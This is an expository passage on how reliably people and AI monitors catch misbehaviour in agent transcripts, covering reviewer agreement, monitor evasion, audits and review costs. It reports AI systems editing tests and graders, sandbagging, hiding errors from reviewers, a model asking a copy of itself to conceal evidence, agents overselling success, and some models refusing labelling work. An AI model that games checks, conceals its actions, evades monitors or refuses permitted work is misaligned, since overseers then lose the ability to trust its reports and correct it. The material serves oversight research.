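They agree on 90 transcripts. But if each had flagged 10 at random, both would have flagged the same transcript 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and passed the same transcript 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82 per cent agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers covered. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

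κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

This figure describes the reviewers' agreement better than 90 per cent does, because both reviewers flagged only 5 of the 15 transcripts that either flagged. If each had flagged 50 transcripts and they had again agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.80.

Prasad and colleagues had a real case of this kind, a task in which the labels to predict were coin tosses, so no honest method could reliably do better than 50 per cent. Their two AI judges agreed on 86.4 per cent of these runs, but kappa was only 0.52. One judge flagged 11.7 per cent of the runs and the other 21.0 per cent. The judges differed mainly in how much of a score above 50 per cent they attributed to luck. A written threshold would probably settle many such disagreements.

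Kappa also depends on how common cheating is in the sample. If two reviewers each catch 90 per cent of cheating and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest runs, and their errors are independent, their kappa is about 0.72 when half of the transcripts contain cheating but about 0.41 when 5 per cent do. Comparing kappas from different datasets can therefore be misleading.

### How often do reviewers agree?

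Several research teams have reported high agreement, though not always between people. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write coding transcripts with and without reward hacks for the TRACE benchmark (*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*), and three software engineers judged the transcripts independently. Jiang and colleagues prompted a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to take shortcuts in programming tasks. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the resulting transcripts, and one person checked a sample of 305 without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked two people whether 200 successes by agents carrying out tasks on websites were genuine or lucky.

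| Dataset | Who is compared | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Three engineers | Is there a reward hack? | | 0.78 |
| TRACE | Three engineers | What type is it? | | 0.82 |
| HackTrace | One person with AI help and mostly AI-made labels | Did the agent take a shortcut? | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| HackTrace | One person with AI help and mostly AI-made labels | What type was it? | 78.5% | |
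| Hippo | Two people | Was the success lucky? | 97.5% | 0.95 |

TRACE's figure of 0.82 is hard to interpret because Deshpande and colleagues describe it in two ways. Their results table gives it as the agreement on the type of hack, but their text gives it as the share of transcripts that the engineers accepted for the dataset. Agreement on whether a hack exists is 0.78. It would be odd for reviewers to agree more on a hack's type than on its existence, unless the comparison of types covers only transcripts in which both reviewers had found a hack.

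The engineers accepted about 81 per cent of the transcripts, and the researchers dropped the rest. Rejections were more common in subjective categories, such as code that an agent made needlessly complex to reach some threshold. The published transcripts are therefore probably clearer than the original set. Some remain tricky, such as one in which the user happily accepts the agent's poor handling of interruptions to a program. A reviewer could easily take this approval as a sign that nothing is wrong.

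The 97.0 per cent in HackTrace is agreement between GPT-5.4 and a human annotator, not between two human reviewers. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made the final decisions. In two of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.4 had flagged a program that always printed the same output, which was the correct answer for every input. In five, the agent had edited the test file, for instance by changing the expected outputs, and the annotator did not count this as a shortcut. The other two were borderline cases in which the agent treated one visible input specially.

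Even with written guidelines, a careful reader and a capable model could disagree about whether changing a test is cheating. Most disagreements about the type of cheating were between similar categories, such as storing all the answers and adding a special rule for some of them. These disagreements matter little to an evaluator who will discard the run anyway, but more to a developer who needs to know which part of the grader to repair.

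The two people in the Hippo study agreed on 195 of 200 transcripts. Four of the five disagreements were about one website, an online shop's administration pages, where agreement was 90 per cent.

The reviewers' task was often easy, because people rarely disagree about whether an answer is missing. Of the 412 successes that the researchers' AI judge had flagged as lucky, 345 contained no final answer. In one case, the agent was looking for projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity, to which a user had contributed. The reference answer was "N/A", meaning there were none. The agent looked at one list, noted that it still had to check elsewhere, and stopped without answering. The automated grader accepted the empty response.

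### Settling disagreements

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough process for getting reliable verdicts on whether agents had completed tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Six computer-science graduate students tried out the applications themselves before judging any agent. Three of them independently replayed each trajectory, labelled it "success" or "fail", and wrote down their reasons.

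All three agreed on 75 per cent of the 1,128 trajectories. When three people split over two possible verdicts, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average pair agreed on

0.75 + 0.25/3 = 83.3 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works with any number of reviewers. The ordinary formula gives about 0.66 for this much disagreement, so the 0.797 is not directly comparable with the kappas above. By either value, these reviewers agreed less than those in the Hippo study. They had to judge trajectories of up to 100 steps, and an agent that wrongly claims success can look convincing.

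Senior reviewers examined the 282 trajectories on which the students disagreed. Two of them discussed each case together until they reached a verdict, instead of accepting the students' majority vote. This makes sense if only one of the three students noticed a problem, such as a file the agent saved in the wrong folder. A vote would overrule that student, but the senior reviewers can use the student's written reason to find the problem. However, the two senior reviewers don't judge independently, so a confident one may persuade a colleague who was right.

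Sun and colleagues discarded 109 trajectories that had quality problems, rather than force a verdict on them, and kept 1,019. Senior reviewers later rechecked 373 of these as candidates for a harder version of the benchmark. They found that 18 labels, about 5 per cent, were wrong despite three independent readings and a procedure for disputes. The other 646 trajectories were not rechecked.

Reviewers sometimes agree because they apply the same rule, rather than because they share a judgement. OSReward counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or confirm it through the website or application. Reviewers who follow this rule will agree that an agent failed if it answered correctly from memory, but a customer who just wants the right answer might disagree. Similarly, two labellers using MALT's categories could agree perfectly with each other, as could two using HackTrace's,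 while the two pairs classify the same hard-coded program differently.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose that 20 of 100 transcripts contain cheating. The agent edits the tests in 10 of them and slows down the clock in the other 10. If two reviewers check only the tests, they will flag the same 10 transcripts. Their kappa will be 1, which is perfect agreement, but they will miss half of the cheating.

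A small check by Prasad and colleagues suggests that AI judges have such blind spots. Their two judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of all 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.87. People then labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the judges' verdicts. In 23 of these, the judges agreed with each other and the human label was clear, but the judges' verdict matched the human label in only 18. In the other five, the judges' agreement would have given an evaluator false reassurance. The sample is too small and too heavily weighted towards difficult runs to show how often the judges are wrong in general, and the people may have made mistakes themselves.

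Using AI to help with a review makes this problem harder to detect. If the annotator's assistant in the HackTrace audit misread a piece of code in the same way as GPT-5.4, the annotator could have confirmed a wrong label in good faith. Jiang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel 107,035 of the transcripts, and it agreed with the existing labels 95.9 per cent of the time. This makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out errors that language models share. A better check would be to have some reviewers assess the same transcripts without AI.

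Agreement between reviewers is also no evidence about transcripts that none of them saw. At first, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge only attempts that passed or changed the visible tests, and they skipped attempts with very short solutions. When they examined 1,000 of the transcripts this filter had excluded, they found shortcuts in 104. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution, so the attempt was too short to pass the filter. The researchers then had the model judge all attempts of the kinds they had missed, which added 8,413 cases to the dataset.

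The choice of sample can also hide errors, because a judge's verdicts can match people's on almost every transcript in a balanced sample while the judge still misses much of what an evaluator is looking for. The Hippo audit contained equal numbers of successes that the AI judge had called genuine and successes it had called lucky, although it had called only about 5 per cent of all successes lucky. On the 194 transcripts where the two people reached the same clear verdict, the judge's verdict matched theirs 94.3 per cent of the time, and it had missed only three lucky successes. But unflagged successes are much more common in the full collection. Scaled up website by website, those three correspond to about 190 missed cases, or a third of all the lucky successes. This estimate is very rough because it depends on three transcripts.

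The comparison also left out six transcripts on which the human reviewers disagreed or could not decide. Removing unclear cases is reasonable for testing whether a judge gets clear ones right. An evaluator who has to produce a score for GPT-5.6 Sol can't remove them so easily, because dropping the doubtful runs widened the interval to 11,400 hours.

To measure accuracy, researchers need evidence other than another reading of the same transcript, and planted shortcuts can provide it. Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts that did not work on a hidden set of data. In tasks that required predicting a number, the typical error rose on the hidden data by a median of 1.005 for runs the judges called reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. This fits the verdicts well, but the judges had seen the hidden scores before deciding, so Prasad and colleagues describe the result as a check of coherence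 rather than independent validation. The comparison would test reviewers' judgement if they gave their verdicts before seeing those scores.

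## Can an agent learn to look good to its reviewers?

The reviewers' mistakes described so far came mostly from what they knew or where they looked. Training can create further mistakes if it rewards an agent for winning people's approval. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead blocked the camera's view with its hand, making it look as if the robot had grasped the object.

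*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which contractors compared pairs of clips. As is usual in training on human feedback, the reward was a model's prediction of their choices. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Dharna and colleagues note that people watched the robot from a single angle. From that angle, a hand in front of the object looked like a grasp, and keeping the hand there takes much less skill than grasping.

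*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of such cases, points out that the agent was not explicitly aware of a human evaluator. People preferred clips where the hand happened to be in the right place, and training made that position more common, so the agent didn't need a plan to fool anyone. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

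### When the reviewer sees only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when people judge an agent from incomplete evidence. Let s be what really happened, G(s) its true value, and o what the reviewer saw. The reviewer considers every course of events s′ that could have produced o and gives each a probability B(s′ | o). The value that the reviewer sees in the attempt is then

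G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities s′. Training on the reviewer's approval raises the average of G_obs, although the designers want a high average of G.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent has installed the drivers for a graphics chip and can now try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the chip for calculations. It can also add a command that keeps any error message out of the log. The agent gets 1 point for stopping after the drivers, 11 for a successful installation, and −4 for a failure that appears in the log. For a hidden failure it gets −4 − r, where r is the penalty for hiding it.

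In an example with r = 5, a hidden failure is worth −9 and the installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it simply stopped. Such a log is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1 to the reviewer.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the reviewer |
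|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 1 | 5 |

The best policy is to attempt the installation honestly, but training on the reviewer's approval would teach the agent to hide its errors. When the installation fails, the agent loses less approval with a silent log than with an error message, as long as the reviewer's suspicion (the probability they assign to a hidden failure) is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50 per cent here.

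More suspicion removes this incentive but can create another. If the reviewer's suspicion is 80 per cent, the reviewer values a silent log at −7. Suppose also that the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The agent should then stop, which is worth 1, but the reviewer values an honest attempt more highly, at −2.5. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because this shows the reviewer that it isn't hiding anything.

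Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, in which the agent gains approval by making people overestimate its work more. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent does worse work so that people underestimate it less. They proved that a policy trained on approval must show at least one of these problems if it is not truly the best policy and the truly best policy would not have won the most approval. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence and that the reviewer does not know the agent's policy, since an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly could work out its average value without seeing any evidence.

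Expertise helps only in part. Knowing more about CUDA does not let a system administrator recover a missing error message, but an expert may distrust a log that shows no errors and check whether the package runs. Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the reviewer could see. This produced the best policy in three of four small test cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the reviewer's choices did not give enough information to determine what the reviewer valued.

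### An experiment with reviewers short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used on the robot hand, to train small models, far behind current ones, on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

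The researchers then had people judge 250 answers from before the training and 250 from after it, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

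The training reward came from substitutes for these people's judgements. For the reading task, the substitute was a model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, it was the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
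|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. Reviewers used the full three minutes for both sets of reading questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. The models' arguments had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more plausible. The later faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas earlier ones usually failed the first test.

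These reviewers were competent, but they had only three minutes for a passage that an ordinary reader would need about fifteen minutes to finish. The benchmark's correct answers came from people with no time limit, so the questions could be judged. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study more or less capable reviewers. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a maintainer who can spend an afternoon on a patch, but they are relevant to anyone who has to get through hundreds of transcripts.

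### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection after rerunning the code. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, they report that the training program had cut each passage to 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that between 86 and 89 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

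The three researchers repeated the reading experiment with the reward from chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle its length, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they returned to shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little. Its accuracy still did not fall as its reward rose, so the original result may also depend on the model or the wording of its instructions.

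Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real judges often have no time to check a long source, and that many developers also shorten their inputs. The critics answered that the paper did not mention these choices and had presented its training as standard practice. They do not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human reviewers.

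The critics are right that the experiment is a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but it is better evidence about reviewers who lack information. Like the person reading the log, the reward model had incomplete information. Arguments that had developed to score well with the reward model also convinced people who had the passage but no time to read it properly. It will be unclear how much of this effect would remain until someone repeats the human study with the full passages in training.

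### Why it matters where the verdict goes

A reviewer's verdict can become much less informative about whether an agent is sound when it is used as the reward. Suppose that 40 of every 100 training runs produce a sound agent, and that reviewers pass 90 per cent of sound agents and 10 per cent of gamed ones. Out of every 100 agents, 36 sound ones and 6 gamed ones pass, so a developer who repeats the training from scratch until an agent passes will get a sound one 86 per cent of the time. But if the reviewers' approval is the reward, training may find a gamed strategy that they always pass. Every agent then passes, and the chance that it is sound may be no better than the original 40 per cent.

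MacDermott makes this argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, and concludes that training against such a detector is doomed but using one to check finished models is a good idea. However, choosing among finished models can also favour those that fool the reviewers. If only 1 agent in 100 is sound, the same reviewers will pass about 11 in 100, and only 8 per cent of those will be sound. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a developer who submits 20 gamed agents has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one through.

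Retraining after each rejection adds to this pressure, because developers keep whichever change to the data or the reward gets the next version approved.

Others think MacDermott's rule is too strict. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on an imperfect measure of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* takes a middle position, in which developers train on some measures and hold others back, because the measures they hold back determine how well they can evaluate the result. A hospital could, for example, train a policy on doctors' objections to dangerous doses, then have a separate group of doctors, whose verdicts never reach the developers, review the finished version.

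### Training against a monitor

In November, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens when a monitor's verdicts do enter the reward, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main experiments, they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems. It could earn full marks by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and without a monitor it learned to do so in all ten training runs.

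The researchers tried two kinds of monitor. One was a much larger language model that read each answer, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that checks the agent's internal activity for signs of cheating. The agent lost points whenever the monitor flagged an answer, yet most runs still ended in reward hacking.

When the language model was the judge, the cheating answers came to include more reassurance. The share that explained the code after presenting it rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5 to 21 per cent. Both features made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating. When the probe was the judge, the agent first exploited cases that the probe already got wrong. Later, the agent's internal activity shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of answer.

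A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. The researchers compared the real monitors with simulated ones whose only errors were random. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate before training, because random errors have no pattern for an agent to learn.

A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, and the penalty for being caught was 3. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of cheating whatever the style of answer, a cheat is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, less than the 1.25 or so for an honest attempt. But if the agent finds a style of answer that the monitor catches only half the time, a cheat is worth 2 points on average, more than an honest attempt.

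Replacing the judge would offer little protection if the new one had the same weaknesses. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy had dropped by 43 per cent, three other language models that had played no part in the training also did about 30 to 34 per cent worse. Wong and colleagues did not test people, so it is not known whether these answers would also mislead an expert.

Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed more of the cheating but gave the agent more reason to evade the monitor. In the harshest version, 40 per cent of runs broke down, with the agent producing almost only wrong answers. A gentler method is to drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. This prevented the shift in internal activity when used with the probe, though some agents still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. It brought no benefit when used with the language-model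 judge.

Making the problems easier also reduced reward hacking, apparently because the agent could get more reward by solving them. Without a monitor, 60 per cent of runs on the easiest set ended in reward hacking, compared with 100 per cent on the hardest.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. This flattery fell to the level of a chatbot trained without the flawed reward when the researchers combined monitors that flagged more answers with easier questions and either a stronger judge or the gentler use of the probe. In the other task, a model wrote biographies and was rewarded for including more details, even invented ones. The improved judge cut reward hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

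Training against a monitor can therefore work, at least for a small model with a known loophole. The researchers could tell that it worked only because they had a reliable way to identify cheating without the monitor. Developers who lack one would see the number of flagged answers fall without knowing why.

### Do fewer visible faults mean a better model?

METR raised this problem in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating made its scores hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's faults were easy to see, because if OpenAI's checks caught cheating and concealment, they would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, since such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

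If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Suppose reviewers detect cheating in 10 per cent of one model's attempts and 2 per cent of its successor's. If they catch 80 per cent of the cheating by each model, the true rate has fallen from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent. But the same figures would appear if the successor still cheated in 12.5 per cent of its attempts and reviewers now caught only 16 per cent of it.

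METR was concerned partly because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. With access to the training records, outside reviewers could at least check whether the faults became rarer after developers started to penalise them. If they did, concealment would be more plausible.

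### When do random audits work?

Reviewers cannot check everything, but occasional checks might be enough if an agent cannot predict them. The standard economic argument is that people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking it, so a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. Agents, however, have already altered the records that reviewers rely on. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines whether the argument holds for agents that can hide what they did.

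In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much effort to put into concealment. Let g be the gain from the violation, c the cost of concealing it, d the probability that an audit still detects it, and S the penalty. A violation doesn't pay if the probability of an audit is at least

(g − c) / (d × S).

This has to hold for every way the agent can hide the violation. Suppose that a violation gains the agent 10 points and that an audit always detects it if the agent hides nothing. With effort equivalent to 4 points, the agent can reduce the chance of detection to 20 per cent. If the penalty is 1,000 points, auditing 1 per cent of attempts deters open violations (10/1,000). Concealment reduces the net gain to 6 points and the expected penalty in an audit to 200 points, so deterring concealed violations requires auditing 3 per cent (6/200).

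Rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions:

- **Some evidence survives.** If the agent could erase all of it for 4 points, d would be zero, and no penalty or number of audits would deter the violation.
- **The penalty can exceed the reward for the task.** If an agent that is caught loses only the 10 points it would have gained, the formula gives 6/2, or 300 per cent, so even auditing every attempt would not be enough.
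- **The agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming.** If it could do so for 2 points, it would violate the rules only when it was safe. Deterring it would then take audits of at least 80 per cent of attempts, however large the penalty.

The second condition is easier to meet with an AI agent than with a person, because the company that trains the agent also sets its rewards and penalties. A person, by contrast, may be unable to pay a huge fine.

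More auditing can also make violations harder to catch. In the example with a penalty of only 10 points, if reviewers audit 20 per cent of attempts, the agent does best by breaking the rules openly, and they catch it 20 per cent of the time. If they audit 80 per cent of attempts, concealment becomes worth the effort, and they catch the agent only 16 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2). A falling catch rate would therefore not be good evidence that the agent's behaviour had improved.

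Another remedy is to make violations less attractive. Some tasks have no authorised solution, and an agent that earns nothing for stopping has little to lose by cheating. Gans and Holden think that this and overly small penalties contributed to OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If the agent in the example earned 7 points for reporting that it could not do the task, cheating would gain it only 3 more. It would lose more than that by concealing the violation, and auditing 30 per cent of attempts would deter open violations even if the only penalty were losing the reward.

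These results come from a mathematical model in which the agent understands the odds and responds to them. Gans and Holden caution that a penalty on paper may not change which action a real agent prefers. If developers include the penalty in training, the audit becomes part of the reward, and the agent may learn to evade it, as Qwen3-4B did. Developers would then need other reviews, with no influence on training, to find out whether violations had stopped or had only become harder to see.

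## What does review cost, and how much of it can AI take over?

Human review takes just as much time when its results aren't used for training, and researchers seldom publish how much. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) do so in *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study of how language-model agents persuade, deceive or threaten one another, for instance when one agent wants another to approve faulty code. To check their AI graders, they paid 247 people from the recruitment site Prolific to judge 300 transcripts. Each transcript took between 10 and 40 minutes to judge, although no conversation in the study ran longer than 16 turns.

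Sun and colleagues took about 800 hours to label the trajectories in OSReward, their benchmark of agents using websites, phones and computers. That is about 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 trajectories they kept, including time spent on discarded trajectories, senior reviewers' discussions and later rechecks. Most of the time went into having three people read each of 1,128 trajectories. That makes 3,384 readings, so an average reading can't have taken more than about 14 minutes.

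Hourly pay varies more than the time per transcript. Smith and colleagues paid £3, £5 or £8 per transcript and at least £12.71 an hour. Agreement between their annotators was low, so a single reading of a transcript may not be reliable. Two other annotation projects give an idea of the range, though neither involved judging agents. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark of translating data-science code, paid $24 an hour for about 1,400 hours of work by people with 5 to 10 years' experience in data science. *TRACER* (2026), a project on simulating the users of AI systems, paid 50 yuan (roughly $7) an hour to annotators with about a year's experience of labelling data.

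A senior doctor or the maintainer of a large codebase would normally cost far more than any of these people. A lower-paid reviewer can usually tell whether an agent finished an online purchase, but not whether a dose of vasopressor was safe.

### How many runs does a reviewer have to read?

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs, the probability that n random runs include at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95 per cent, n must be at least

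ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of runs, reviewers need to read 299 random runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case, assuming they recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 80 per cent of cases, they find one in just 0.8 per cent of runs and need to read 373. At 15 minutes per run, reading 299 runs takes about 75 hours and reading 373 takes about 93. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, even perfect reviewers would need 2,995 runs and about 750 hours.

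A reviewer who reads 299 random runs and finds no instance of a behaviour can say with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in less than 1 per cent of runs. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the cases, the limit rises to 1.25 per cent. An evaluator can estimate how many cases reviewers miss by secretly adding known cases to the runs they read.

Finding a case is also much easier than measuring a rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, 299 runs contain three cases on average, but finding three is compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The formula assumes the runs are independent. If an agent attempts each of 30 tasks ten times and always cheats on the same one, the reviewer learns little more from 300 runs than from 30.

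In real use, some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to find by reading a random sample of sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of overselling success, and about the same share contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert. At a rate of 2 per cent, a reviewer who reads 149 random sessions has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, but would have to read all 8,600 to find every case.

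### Letting a monitor read first

METR tested a monitoring system on MALT, its set of labelled transcripts. A language model receives each transcript in pieces, and every piece comes with the first five messages to show what the task was. The model returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason, and the evaluator sets the minimum score for human review.

Lowering the threshold at which a monitor flags a transcript catches more cheating but raises more false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5 per cent of benign transcripts in the time they normally have for an evaluation. At the threshold that produces this rate, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging, most of it staged.

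Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 runs, 2 per cent of which contain cheating, and a monitor that catches 85 per cent of those. The monitor flags 170 of the 200 cheating runs and misses 30. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest runs. At 15 minutes each, people can read the 660 flagged runs in 165 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000. At the $24 an hour that the data scientists earned for ORCA, the review costs about $4,000 instead of $60,000.

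The same monitor is much less efficient when cheating is rare:

| Base rate | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Hours to read the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 150 | 450 | 65% | 325 |
| 2% | 170 | 30 | 490 | 26% | 165 |
| 0.2% | 17 | 3 | 499 | 3% | 129 |

With a base rate of 0.2 per cent, reviewers spend 129 hours to confirm 17 cases. They also dismiss about 29 false flags for every real one, which may make them quicker to dismiss later flags. Reviewers' own mistakes add to the monitor's. If they recognise 80 per cent of the cheating in the flagged runs, the evaluator in the 2 per cent example finds 136 of the 200 cases.

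The 30 missed cases are scattered among 9,340 unflagged runs, so reviewers would have to read roughly 900 of those runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one missed case. That would take about 225 hours, longer than reading all the flagged runs. An evaluator short of time will be tempted to skip this step, but the missed cases can be as obvious as the slowed-down clock in MALT.

Lowering the threshold may not help much either. METR noticed that monitors rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, so a lower threshold may flag few additional transcripts. METR put little effort into improving the monitors' instructions, and it expects better instructions and more capable models to catch more.

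### Do newer monitors solve the problem?

A year after METR published MALT, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* Their monitors were two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With false alarms again at 5 per cent, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. In one case they all caught, OpenAI's o3 had found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function to pass every submission.

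OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, one of the news reports that followed in November, reports more exactly that GPT-5 caught 98 per cent of reward hacking and that catch rates for sandbagging ranged from 71 to 81 per cent. GPT-5 was also the best monitor in METR's own test, where the top catch rate was 87 per cent, so newer models cannot explain the whole improvement. METR warned that its estimates were noisy because MALT contains so few cases of reward hacking.

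According to OpenTools, the monitors would raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a catch rate of 98 per cent and false alarms on 5 per cent of honest logs, that ratio implies a base rate of a little over 3 per cent. At a base rate of 2 per cent, there would be 5,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches. Raising the catch rate would barely change the ratio, because it is already 98 per cent. Reviewers would save more time if the monitor raised fewer false alarms.

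Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An evaluator can make that estimate without knowing which flags are right. If the monitor catches a share d of the cases and wrongly flags a share f of honest runs, then

base rate = (share of runs flagged − f) / (d − f).

In the example with 10,000 runs, the monitor flags 6.6 per cent of them, and (0.066 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) gives the correct answer of 2 per cent. But when misbehaviour is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate, f. If f is really 5 per cent but the evaluator believes it is 4, the formula gives 3.2 per cent; if the evaluator believes it is 6, the formula gives 0.8 per cent. Someone therefore has to measure f precisely, using human labels on transcripts like the ones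 under review. A quicker safeguard is to have people read 100 of the 660 flagged runs, chosen at random, which takes 25 hours and shows roughly what share of the flags are real.

AI judges also do worst on the cases where people most need help. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on 284 difficult trajectories, most of which had divided their human annotators. The question had only two possible answers, yet the best model was right less than 70 per cent of the time, and the average was 52 per cent. The judges typically erred by accepting an agent's false claim that it had finished. An evaluator who gives the easy cases to such a judge still has to pay people to review the hard ones, which take longer.

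Cost also limits AI review. Sun and colleagues found the most accurate judges, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, far too expensive for the millions of verdicts needed to train an agent. They trained two smaller judges that came closest to this accuracy for a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

Some of the newest models may also refuse the work. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs for Hall and Thompson, who suspect that different instructions would have prevented the refusals.

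### Where to spend a limited number of checks

An evaluator who cannot check every attempt has to choose which ones to check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice during training. The agents earned rewards by passing an easy-to-run test that they could fool, and the researchers could run a stricter test on only about a third of the passes. The stricter test was also automatic, so no person read the attempts.

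The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the average for their group. If k of the K answers in a group pass and the rest fail, the strength of the reinforcement for each pass is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

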